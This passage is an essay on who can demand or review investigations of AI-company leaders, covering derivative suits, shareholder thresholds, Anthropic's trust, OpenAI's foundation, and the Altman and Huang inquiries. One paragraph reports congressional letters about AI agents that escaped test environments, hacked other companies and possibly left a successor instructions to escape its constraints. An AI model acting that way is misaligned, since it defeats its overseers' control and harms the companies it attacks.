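Letting a committee dismiss suits can reduce a company's value even if the committee is perfectly independent. *Information and Deterrence in Shareholder Derivative Litigation* presents a mathematical model in which this can happen, although the committee is unbiased and knows more than the court about which suits are worth bringing. Suppose an executive takes $1 million and recovering it would cost $2 million. A committee looking only at this suit would sensibly drop it, but other executives would then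 learn that they can take $1 million without being sued. A company may do better if it can commit to suing even when the suit loses money, and a committee that can dismiss suits makes that threat less believable.

### When the rejected committee is right

The defendants in the Oracle case eventually won summary judgment in the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2004. The court said its reasoning largely tracked the report it had refused to rely on the year before. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2005. Myers adds that a parallel suit in another state ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish that the claims had merit.

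McCormick thinks the same may happen at Coinbase. Its committee found no evidence that any defendant held important confidential information when selling. Grabski had relied partly on a valuation prepared for tax purposes. The committee said a rational investor would not have given it much weight, because companies like to keep such valuations low and Coinbase had received several others that varied widely. It also concluded that many defendants had not wanted to sell and did so only to give the new market enough shares to trade. Coinbase had rejected a lock-up for the same reason. McCormick called the committee's account "a compelling narrative" that might lead to summary judgment if the undisputed facts support it.

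In the Oracle case, the company paid for an investigation that the court would not accept and then for more litigation, which ended with the result the committee had recommended. Shareholders bear this cost of strict review. Someone might conclude that the court was wrong to reject the committee.

An example with invented numbers shows why it was not. Suppose that half of all accused executives are guilty. An independent committee clears 90% of the innocent and, because it sometimes misses evidence, 20% of the guilty. A friendly committee clears 99% of the innocent and 80% of the guilty. If the independent committee clears an executive, the chance that he is guilty falls from 50% to about 18%. If the friendly committee clears him, the chance falls only to about 45%.

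The friendly committee is right about nearly every innocent person it judges, so we should expect some rejected committees to be correct. But it also clears most of the guilty, and an outsider who sees only the clearance can't tell the two groups apart. Even among the people the independent committee clears, nearly one in five is guilty. Independence makes a finding more credible, but whether the finding is correct still depends on the evidence and on how well the investigators understood it.

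By the same arithmetic, when a friendly committee finds against the subject, the chance that he is guilty rises to about 95%, because such a committee finds against 20% of the guilty and only 1% of the innocent. Ties to the subject are therefore a reason to doubt a clearance, but not a finding of misconduct. Ties to his rivals or critics have the opposite effect.

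## Who can demand or review an investigation at an AI company

Chancellor McCormick examined Gokul Rajaram's ties only because a Coinbase shareholder had sued and the board's committee then asked her to end the suit. Shareholders at many AI companies would find it hard to get that far. To bring a derivative suit, a shareholder must have owned stock when the alleged wrong happened, own enough to meet any ownership threshold, and be able to find out what happened. OpenAI has few outside shareholders and is controlled by a charity, and SpaceX has set its threshold at tens of billions of dollars.

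### Five companies in December 2026

| Company | Legal form | Listed? | Who chooses the directors | Who could bring a derivative suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation, under a Delaware nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | No | The Foundation | Its shareholders, including Microsoft, other investors and staff who hold stock |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | A trust chooses the majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest | Its shareholders |
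| SpaceX, which runs SpaceXAI | Texas corporation | Nasdaq, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through his majority of the votes | Holders of about 3% of the shares |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Delaware corporation | Nasdaq | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes | Its shareholders |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Nasdaq | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 61% of the votes | Its shareholders |

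Three of these companies were private at the start of 2026, and two have since listed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought his AI start-up xAI early in the year and raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in November. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to list, but it told Fortune (2026) that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

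### Owning the right shares at the right time

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law allows a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, only by someone who owned shares when the alleged wrong took place, or who inherited them or otherwise received them by operation of law. Early investors and employees who held Anthropic shares in July 2026 can therefore sue over something its leaders did that month, but someone who bought shares on the first day of trading can't. This means the right to sue is of little use to public investors until some time after a listing.

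Shareholders in a private company often have reasons to stay quiet. An employee may be waiting for the company to approve a share sale. A venture fund wants a place in the next funding round, as Rajaram did. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the October 2025 restructuring, but it is also a business partner with a lot to lose from a public fight.

Directors of public benefit corporations have an additional duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth of stock if that is less.

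Listing greatly lowers this threshold. OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so 2% would be worth roughly $25 billion. If it lists, its threshold will fall to $2 million. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so about 18,000 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. Many pension funds could hold that many alone.

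The 2% rule doesn't apply to ordinary claims, so the holder of a single OpenAI share could bring, for example, a claim that a chief executive steered company money into his own investments. But a claim that directors sacrificed safety for profit could well fall under the rule, and outsiders can't bring it at all. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people would gain from the stated benefit.

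Even a shareholder who meets the threshold faces a standard that is lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy their balancing duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller, so courts have had little occasion to rule on the limits of that leeway.

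### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes how power over the company is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on everything that shareholders in general decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Two of the co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board.

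Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the structure with Zuckerberg's and Musk's control over their companies. The comparison is fair for the 50.1% held by Anthropic's founders, but neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has to accept a board majority that somebody else picked.

The Trust could act as a check if someone accused Dario Amodei of misconduct. The directors it appoints could form a committee without his vote, and the Trust could replace directors who refused. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trust agreement is also not public, so outsiders can't check what the trustees may do (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). In October, before the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, which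 left the board evenly split between the Trust's directors and the others. The charter let the chief executive break ties. A board with that rule should suspend it whenever the chief executive is under investigation.

A Trust-appointed majority also makes it harder to get a judge involved. A shareholder arguing demand futility has to disqualify at least half the board, and directors appointed by the Trust are harder to challenge than directors the chief executive recruited. Since the listing, they can also benefit from the heightened presumption in section 144. If most directors survive the challenge, the suit ends early, the board never needs a special litigation committee, and no judge applies Zapata review. That may be the right result for a good board, but employees and the public would then depend on what the board chose to publish.

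An Anthropic committee investigating the company's leaders should also hire a law firm other than Wilson Sonsini, which advised Coinbase's committee. The cover of Anthropic's Form S-1 lists Wilson Sonsini among the company's own counsel.

### SpaceX's 3% rule

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The next year, Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which lets companies require up to 3% ownership for a derivative suit, according to The Texas Lawbook. SpaceX adopted the full 3%, a stake that Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* valued at roughly $53 billion. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach that threshold, but only the largest institutions could realistically do so, and they rarely sue the companies they invest in.

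Someone who assembled 3% would face further obstacles. SpaceX's bylaws require disputes about how the company is run to go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court decides it has no jurisdiction. Shareholders give up jury trials and can't bring class actions, in which one person sues for many. They also have to plead their claims in more detail than usual, a requirement that Lowndes calls legally untested.

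Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that the ban on class actions does not itself bar derivative claims, the suits a company with a controlling shareholder is most likely to face. The 3% rule applies to those claims. Fortune (2026) reports that officials in New York and California objected to the rule.

The $53 billion threshold blocks nearly every strong suit as well as the weak ones. The companies argue that people with a handful of shares file weak suits to extract legal fees at all shareholders' expense, but a threshold of a few million dollars would answer most of that complaint. A board that faces no realistic prospect of a suit has no legal need for a special litigation committee. Anyone who wants an independent investigation at SpaceX has to persuade Musk's board, a very large investor or a regulator.

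### Tesla's shareholders and xAI

Tesla shareholders have tried to hold Musk to account for how he built xAI, a separate company. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other shareholders sued him and Tesla's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They alleged that Musk had promoted Tesla as an AI company while founding a private competitor, and that xAI had hired Tesla's engineers and received scarce Nvidia processors meant for Tesla. They also accused the directors of letting him do it, and asked the court to order him to give Tesla his stake in xAI.

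The shareholders' claim belongs to Tesla because Tesla allegedly lost the people, the chips and the business opportunity. An AI company's leader may therefore have to answer in court for harm to another company he runs, even when no shareholder of the AI company is willing to sue. The same approach could work wherever a founder has several companies that share staff or buy from each other.

Whether shareholders can bring such a case depends on the other company's rules. Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas on the day the pension fund sued, and in May 2025 Tesla's board began requiring shareholders to own at least 3% of the company's stock to bring a case like this. A pension fund of similar size that noticed the same pattern today would have no practical way to start one.

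### Alphabet and Meta

A shareholder of Alphabet or Meta doesn't need a minimum stake to demand an investigation. Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own, so an accusation against its leaders would normally go to Alphabet's board, and a judge would consider whether Alphabet's directors are independent.

Alphabet and Meta have both faced serious derivative suits despite their founders' control. In 2019 Alphabet's board formed a special litigation committee in response to suits alleging that directors had mishandled sexual misconduct by executives. The parties settled in 2020, and Alphabet committed $310 million over ten years to diversity and inclusion programmes. Meta's shareholders took Zuckerberg and other current and former directors to trial in Delaware in July 2025 over privacy violations, and the parties settled on the second day.

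Settlements like these can change a company, but they often leave the public without an authoritative account of what happened. They also mean the judge no longer has to decide whether the committee was independent. In 2025, Meta considered leaving Delaware, and a move to Texas would let its board adopt a 3% rule, as Tesla's did.

### What shareholders can read

Before suing, a shareholder of a Delaware company can demand to inspect its books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Judges used to sometimes order companies to produce emails when the formal papers left gaps. Since Delaware amended the law in 2025, shareholders can generally get only a fixed list of documents, including the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors, annual financial statements, and directors' and officers' questionnaires about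 their independence.

The questionnaires are useful to anyone checking an investigator's ties, but they cover only what the company asked about and the director remembered. Rajaram's referral emails, for example, would not appear in them.

If a listed company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get other records, a shareholder needs a compelling reason and strong evidence. An executive accused of hiding a failed safety test may have discussed it only in chat messages, so the shareholder may never see the evidence needed to sue. Texas also narrowed its inspection rights in 2025.

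Private companies can be even harder to inspect, since start-ups often ask employees who receive shares to sign away their inspection rights. Listed companies have to disclose more without being asked. For example, federal rules require them to report transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. A listed AI company that invested in its chief executive's start-up would normally have to tell its shareholders.

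### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. It also owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so it could sue on the company's behalf as a shareholder. But in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If someone accused him of misconduct, the Foundation directors with the power to intervene would mostly be people who serve with him on that board.

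A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. In the United States, that job falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can go to court to protect charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general has this role for the OpenAI Foundation because it is incorporated there, and California's does because OpenAI's headquarters and much of its charitable property are there. Both spent well over a year examining OpenAI's restructuring before they let it go ahead.

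Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement on October 28, 2025 that she did not object, on several conditions:

- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model.
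- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.
- The company gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on the same day. He said he had secured the company's commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and its promise to stay in California.

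These terms concern who controls the company and how it handles risky models. None of them entitles an attorney general to order an investigation of an executive, approve the investigators or read their report. To do so, the two offices have to rely on their general powers over charities. California's powers are broad, and its attorney general can investigate a charity and require people to testify and produce documents. The safety committee can stop a release, but stopping a release doesn't establish whether an executive lied about a model.

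The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would be the natural people to oversee an inquiry into Altman. But the other six directors could outvote them, so the Foundation would have to delegate its full authority to the two in advance.

Attorneys general have weaknesses as supervisors. Jennings and Bonta are elected officials with limited staff and many other charities to watch, and nobody can force them to act. Their advantage is that anyone can complain to them. A safety researcher with no shares in OpenAI can't bring a derivative suit but can write to either of them.

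### When a charity appoints the committee

If someone managed to sue on a charity's behalf, its board could try to end the case with a special litigation committee. *Janssen v. Best & Flanagan*, a 2003 decision of the Minnesota Supreme Court, is a leading case on whether a court should accept such a committee's decision. The Minneapolis Police Relief Association, a nonprofit that provided police pensions, had lost millions of dollars in an investment fraud. Some of its members sued its law firm, Best & Flanagan, on the association's behalf. The association asked an outside lawyer whether to pursue the claim. He advised against it, and the trial judge dismissed the suit.

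An appeals court held that Minnesota nonprofits had no power to use such a committee. The Supreme Court disagreed and saw no good reason to give nonprofit boards less room for judgment than business boards. But a nonprofit that wants a court to defer to its committee has to show that the committee acted in good faith and was independent enough of the board to review the suit dispassionately. The association had not shown this. The court also refused to let it improve the investigation, because derivative suits would lose much of their value if boards could keep repairing a bad inquiry until a court accepted it.

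A Minnesota ruling doesn't bind a Delaware court, and this one followed the more deferential tradition of states like New York. Its refusal to allow a second attempt is still a good rule for any charity, because a board that knows it has only one chance has a reason to choose the right investigator first. The harder problem for OpenAI is finding someone who can sue. The police association in the Minnesota case had members who could, but the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so an attorney general would probably have to start the case.

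### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked for the kind of information that shareholders struggle to get. On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He cited reports that OpenAI's board had created an audit committee after Altman's return in 2023 to review potential conflicts among directors and officers, including Altman, but had not disclosed the details.

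Comer's main example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. According to the *Wall Street Journal* reporting he cited, Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees reportedly avoided a chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. If that is right, the written record could understate how worried they were, and investigators would need to interview them.

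Comer asked OpenAI for a briefing from the officer who oversees the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and the company's conflict-of-interest policies, both by May 22. The document request is broad enough to cover anything the committee had concluded about Altman. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

A letter like this is only a request. Comer could follow it with a subpoena, and the House can vote to hold someone who ignores one in contempt. But the inquiry belongs to a Congress that ends in January 2027, and the next committee chair would decide whether to resume it.

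Six Republican state attorneys general took the same allegations to the SEC, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. They argued that self-dealing could hurt pension funds and ordinary investors, who would hold OpenAI shares automatically through index funds once the company went public. The SEC can subpoena private companies when it suspects securities fraud, so it doesn't have to wait for OpenAI to go public.

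Democrats have focused on safety. In August 2026, 51 of them signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They gave OpenAI until August 24 to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

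In October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again after OpenAI dismissed safety researchers. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's models paused until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Congress can get and publish documents that no shareholder would see. But its members are poor judges of independence because they have parties, donors and voters to please. An inquiry can also end when the majority loses interest. A board should treat a letter from Congress as a reason to commission a proper investigation, and should not offer its reply to the letter as a substitute for one.

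### Who can compel, review and publish

| Who | What they can compel | Whether they can review an investigation's independence | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shareholder of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet or Meta | Board papers and independence questionnaires; emails and testimony only through a lawsuit | Yes, by asking a judge, mainly if a special litigation committee tries to end the suit | Court filings, unless the judge seals them |
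| A shareholder of SpaceX | Fewer records, and a derivative suit only with about 3% of the shares | Hardly ever in practice | Little, especially if the dispute goes to arbitration |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Anything it can obtain by appointing and removing the company's directors | Yes, but most of its own directors have sat on the company's board | Whatever its board agrees to release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly, but it can replace a majority of the directors | Informally, through the directors it elects | Whatever the trustees know and are free to disclose |
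| The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Documents and testimony about charitable assets, mainly at OpenAI | Yes, if they open an inquiry or go to court | Findings, settlements and court complaints |
| The SEC and the Justice Department | Documents and testimony about suspected breaches of federal law | Yes, when deciding how much credit a company deserves for cooperating | Charges, settlements and some reports |
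| The chair of a House committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Yes, through hearings, but without a legal test | Nearly everything the committee receives |
| Other members of Congress | Nothing | Only by asking questions | Their letters and any replies |
| Employees without shares, and the public | Nothing | No, but they can complain to a regulator or an attorney general | What the law and their contracts let them disclose |

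## Two investigations measured against the test: OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, agreed four days later to take him back, and then commissioned an investigation. Nvidia's board began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, accepted his resignation within days, and reinstated him while the investigators were still working. Nvidia makes chips rather than AI models, but most large AI companies depend on its chips. Its directors face the same problem.

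No judge has applied Zapata review to either investigation. OpenAI's directors in 2023 ran a charity, which has no shareholders to sue them, and Nvidia has not asked a court to end a suit on its investigators' advice. Anyone can still apply the criteria to both investigations, including the rule that the committee has the burden of proof.

Applying that rule to public information alone is a harsher test than a court would apply, because a committee can give a court sworn statements and internal documents that neither company has published. If OpenAI or Nvidia falls short on a point here, it has not shown that its investigators were independent, but better evidence could still show that they were.

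### OpenAI's review

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also took him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and by November 21 the board had agreed to rehire Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the board.

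Taylor and Summers formed the special committee that oversaw the review. On December 8 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the former board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

Some of the findings favoured the directors who had dismissed Altman. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, and that they had acted within their broad discretion.

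Other findings favoured Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. They had lost trust in him, but not over product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman. The full board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, two of whom were on the committee. The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

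Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz questioned the review's independence in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. They reported that Taylor and Summers had been chosen in close conversation with Altman, and that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Defenders of the review replied that it had been "independent, careful, comprehensive" and had not needed a formal report.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

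Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company and its leaders, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and witnesses testified under oath about some of the events behind the dismissal.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. In a deposition before the trial, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had taken much of the material on trust from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also said he had waited to propose removing Altman until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with him.

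Murati testified by video that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal department thought a new model could skip review by the company's deployment safety board. Altman defended his honesty on the witness stand.

Sutskever's account supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not made a full inquiry, but Murati's complicates the finding that product safety did not drive the decision. If the directors distrusted Altman partly because of what he had told colleagues about a safety check, their loss of trust was hard to separate from their concern about safety. WilmerHale may have examined that episode and thought it minor, but nobody outside can check without a report.

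In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. His claims therefore failed without a ruling on Altman's candour or the independence of the review.

### Nvidia's inquiry

Huang admitted a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator that bought Nvidia's chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026) says American officials reportedly suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China has rejected the claims. The relationship matters to the board because American rules restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China and company policy requires senior managers to report such relationships.

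- **November 8.** Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers, would oversee an investigation. In the same statement, the board expressed confidence in Huang and said it had no reason to believe that he or anyone else had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets.
- **November 10.** The independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.
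- **November 11 and 12.** Huang resigned, and the next day a long-serving director, Harvey Jones, became chairman. These dates come from Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026), a page that tracks the inquiry.
- **November 17.** Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.
- **November 23.** The board announced that it had unanimously reinstated him. President Donald Trump had urged it to.
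- **December 3.** Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not disclosed the relationship to the board.
- **December 4.** Nvidia told the SEC that its quarterly report would be late because it had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls. On the same day an investor, Rob Jennis, sued the directors in Delaware for reinstating Huang.

Nvidia said on December 4 that the investigation was still going on. By December 8 the committee had not published any conclusion.

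### Who chose the investigators

At OpenAI, Altman had a legitimate say in the deal that brought him back, because he could refuse to return. The directors who had dismissed him also had to accept the new board for the deal to work. But the same negotiation settled who would investigate him, and he shouldn't have had any say in that.

This would not necessarily have disqualified the committee in Delaware, where the El Pollo Loco committee survived a similar objection. But the circumstances, along with any other ties, would have counted against Taylor and Summers, who would have had to explain them.

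OpenAI could have avoided the problem by recruiting an investigator after the deal, without consulting Altman. It did recruit three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. But it announced their election on the same day as the review's result, too late for them to oversee the review. Searching for an investigator in December might have delayed WilmerHale's review by a few weeks.

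Nvidia's announcements do not name the committee's members, so outsiders can't check them for ties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably head the inquiry. YAC News, a little-known outlet, reports in *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) that Jones sits on the board committees that handle investigations. Neither article establishes who is conducting this investigation.

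A spokesman said Huang would take no part in choosing the lawyers. This was the right rule, but the company should also say who chose the committee's members and whether Huang influenced that choice.

### Ties to the chief executive

Taylor's most important known tie to OpenAI is his start-up, Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. He co-founded it in 2023 and launched it publicly in February 2024, while WilmerHale was still investigating. Sierra reportedly relies on OpenAI's technology, so Taylor was investigating the head of one of his suppliers. As chief executive, Altman could influence the prices Sierra paid and its access to new models.

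It is unclear how strong this tie was. It would be weak if Sierra could have moved to another developer's models in a week. Taylor was also already wealthy and well known, but in the Coinbase case Gokul Rajaram's wealth did not make up for his business ties. OpenAI could answer most of the doubts by publishing what Sierra paid it at the time, whether Sierra had any special terms, and how Taylor handled the conflict.

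As far as the public can tell, Summers ran no comparable business on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has not published an account of his earlier dealings with Altman. If Taylor's tie raised a real doubt about the committee's independence, Summers's own independence would not have removed it, because the committee had only two members.

Nvidia has ten directors besides Huang, and about half have known him for a long time or have ties to the company's lawyers. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, describe them:

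- Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens were venture capitalists who invested in Nvidia early and joined its board in 1993. Stevens left in 2006 and returned two years later.
- Harvey Jones also joined in 1993 and Brooke Seawell in 1997. They are the former chief executive and finance chief of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software that has supplied Nvidia.
- Stephen Neal joined in 2019. He is the chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm, and has advised Nvidia on governance.
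- Dawn Hudson, a former Pepsi-Cola executive, joined in 2013. John Dabiri, an engineering professor, and Aarti Shah, formerly of the drug company Eli Lilly, joined in 2020.
- Melissa Lora, formerly of Taco Bell, joined in 2023, and Suzanne Nora Johnson, formerly of Goldman Sachs, joined in July 2026.

The ten directors have served about 161 years in total, and the first four account for roughly 126 of those. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve for eight years at most. By that standard, Nvidia should already have replaced five of the ten.

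Delaware law has no such limit, and decades of service alone do not establish a close friendship. But Coxe, Stevens, Jones and Seawell have watched Huang build one of the most valuable companies in the world, and each can claim some of the credit. To conclude that he had deceived them for months, they would have to admit that they had misjudged a man they had supervised for most of their careers.

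Their Nvidia shares also give them a stake in the outcome. Stanciuc reports that Jones and Seawell held shares worth a combined $1.86 billion in June. At that value, a fall of 7.8%, like the one on December 4, would cost them about $145 million. Delaware judges usually think large shareholdings give directors a reason to protect the company, and these two would lose a lot of money if a cover-up later failed. In the short run, though, a mild report that kept Huang in his job might be worth more to them than a severe one.

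Neal's tie to Cooley needs a different check because Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was a partner there before he joined Nvidia in 2017. The investigators may have to ask what Nvidia's lawyers knew, how they handled internal complaints and what outside advice they received. If Neal leads the inquiry, he could have to judge the work of his old firm and a former colleague.

Nora Johnson, Lora, Shah and Dabiri look like the strongest candidates on the existing board, because they joined late and have worked mostly outside the chip industry. Their social ties and investments are not public. Like the other six directors, they voted to reinstate Huang, which counts against them.

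### The lawyers and who hired them

OpenAI's special committee hired WilmerHale, so the committee was the firm's client, as a board should want. OpenAI has not published a list of the firm's other work for the company, for the many companies Altman has invested in, or for Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI's stability. The firm may have had no conflicts, but under Zapata review the committee would have to produce that list.

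Nvidia said on November 10 that the "independent members" of its board had hired Wachtell, but on November 23 it said the committee had. If the client is the whole group of independent directors, Kim reports to the people who reinstated Huang and would have to tell them if that was a mistake. If the client is the committee, he may report to only a few of them. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the engagement letter with the fees removed.

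Kim's experience as a federal prosecutor suits an inquiry into possible violations of export law, but it doesn't show how much work Wachtell has done for Nvidia's directors, investors or large customers, or whether the firm has agreed to refuse new work from them. Nvidia has announced only that the investigation will be "thorough and independent".

### Scope and power

OpenAI gave WilmerHale a fairly broad brief. The firm reviewed the events around Altman's removal, the management and governance issues raised with the previous board, and other issues it identified itself. OpenAI says the committee gave the firm the resources and authority it needed.

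But Altman ran the company throughout the review, and many of the witnesses worked for him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had recently signed a letter demanding his return, so an employee with a complaint might have hesitated to make it. OpenAI has not explained how it protected witnesses, and it created an anonymous whistleblower hotline only when the review ended.

The committee could also only make recommendations to the board. In practice this mattered little, because Taylor and Summers were a majority of the board when it received their recommendation. It would have mattered if they had proposed removing Altman and the staff had threatened to leave again.

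Nvidia's inquiry has widened, which is a good sign. It began with reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that the investigators are also examining possible breaches of export-control rules and Huang's relationships with employees. They are also looking into a relationship between Ajay Puri, the former head of worldwide sales operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. A committee determined to clear Huang would have little reason to add these subjects unless regulators or lawsuits were about to raise them anyway.

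The committee has less power over Huang's job. The board brought him back before the investigators finished, so the decision evidently did not depend on their findings. The board has promised that the inquiry "will proceed to conclusion", but it has not said whether the committee could dismiss him or whether the board must follow the committee's advice. He is again in charge of employees whom the investigators may need to interview.

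The board has made two changes that could help. It is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee, and it has formed a National Security and Export Control Committee of independent directors with its own lawyers. The new committee oversees some of the matters Kim is investigating, so the board should say whether the committee or Kim decides if they disagree.

### What the boards said before the facts were in

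OpenAI rehired Altman before it hired WilmerHale, which created a strong incentive to clear him. A serious finding would have meant undoing the agreement that put Taylor and Summers on the board, and perhaps losing most of the staff. The committee did at least wait until the end of the review to declare its confidence in him.

A judge would probably not find that the investigation lacked independence because of the rehiring alone. Taylor and Summers had not dismissed Altman and had never publicly defended his conduct during the review, so they could have presented his return as a temporary measure to keep the company together. A provisional appointment that ended when WilmerHale reported would have helped.

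Nvidia's case is worse. Its board declared confidence in Huang in the announcement that opened the inquiry. After he resigned, the board ruled out bringing him back, then reversed itself six days later. On November 23, Nvidia said the directors were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor" and confident that he posed no national security risk. Jones added that they had "every confidence" in him.

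Those are two of the main questions the committee was supposed to answer. Ten independent directors cast the unanimous vote, and the committee consists only of independent directors, so every member has already taken a public position on the person they are investigating, unless the board has since added someone. One such statement was enough to discredit HealthSouth's committee.

The directors can argue that running a company and investigating one are separate tasks. Nvidia needed a leader, customers and employees wanted Huang back, and an inquiry into export controls could take a year. A board can decide that the best available chief executive should keep working while lawyers establish the facts. This defence would be stronger if the board had not also said that Huang had been candid enough. On December 3 he testified that he had not told the board about the relationship. The directors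 may have been judging only his candour in their November meetings, but they did not make this distinction in the announcement.

### Washington's assurances

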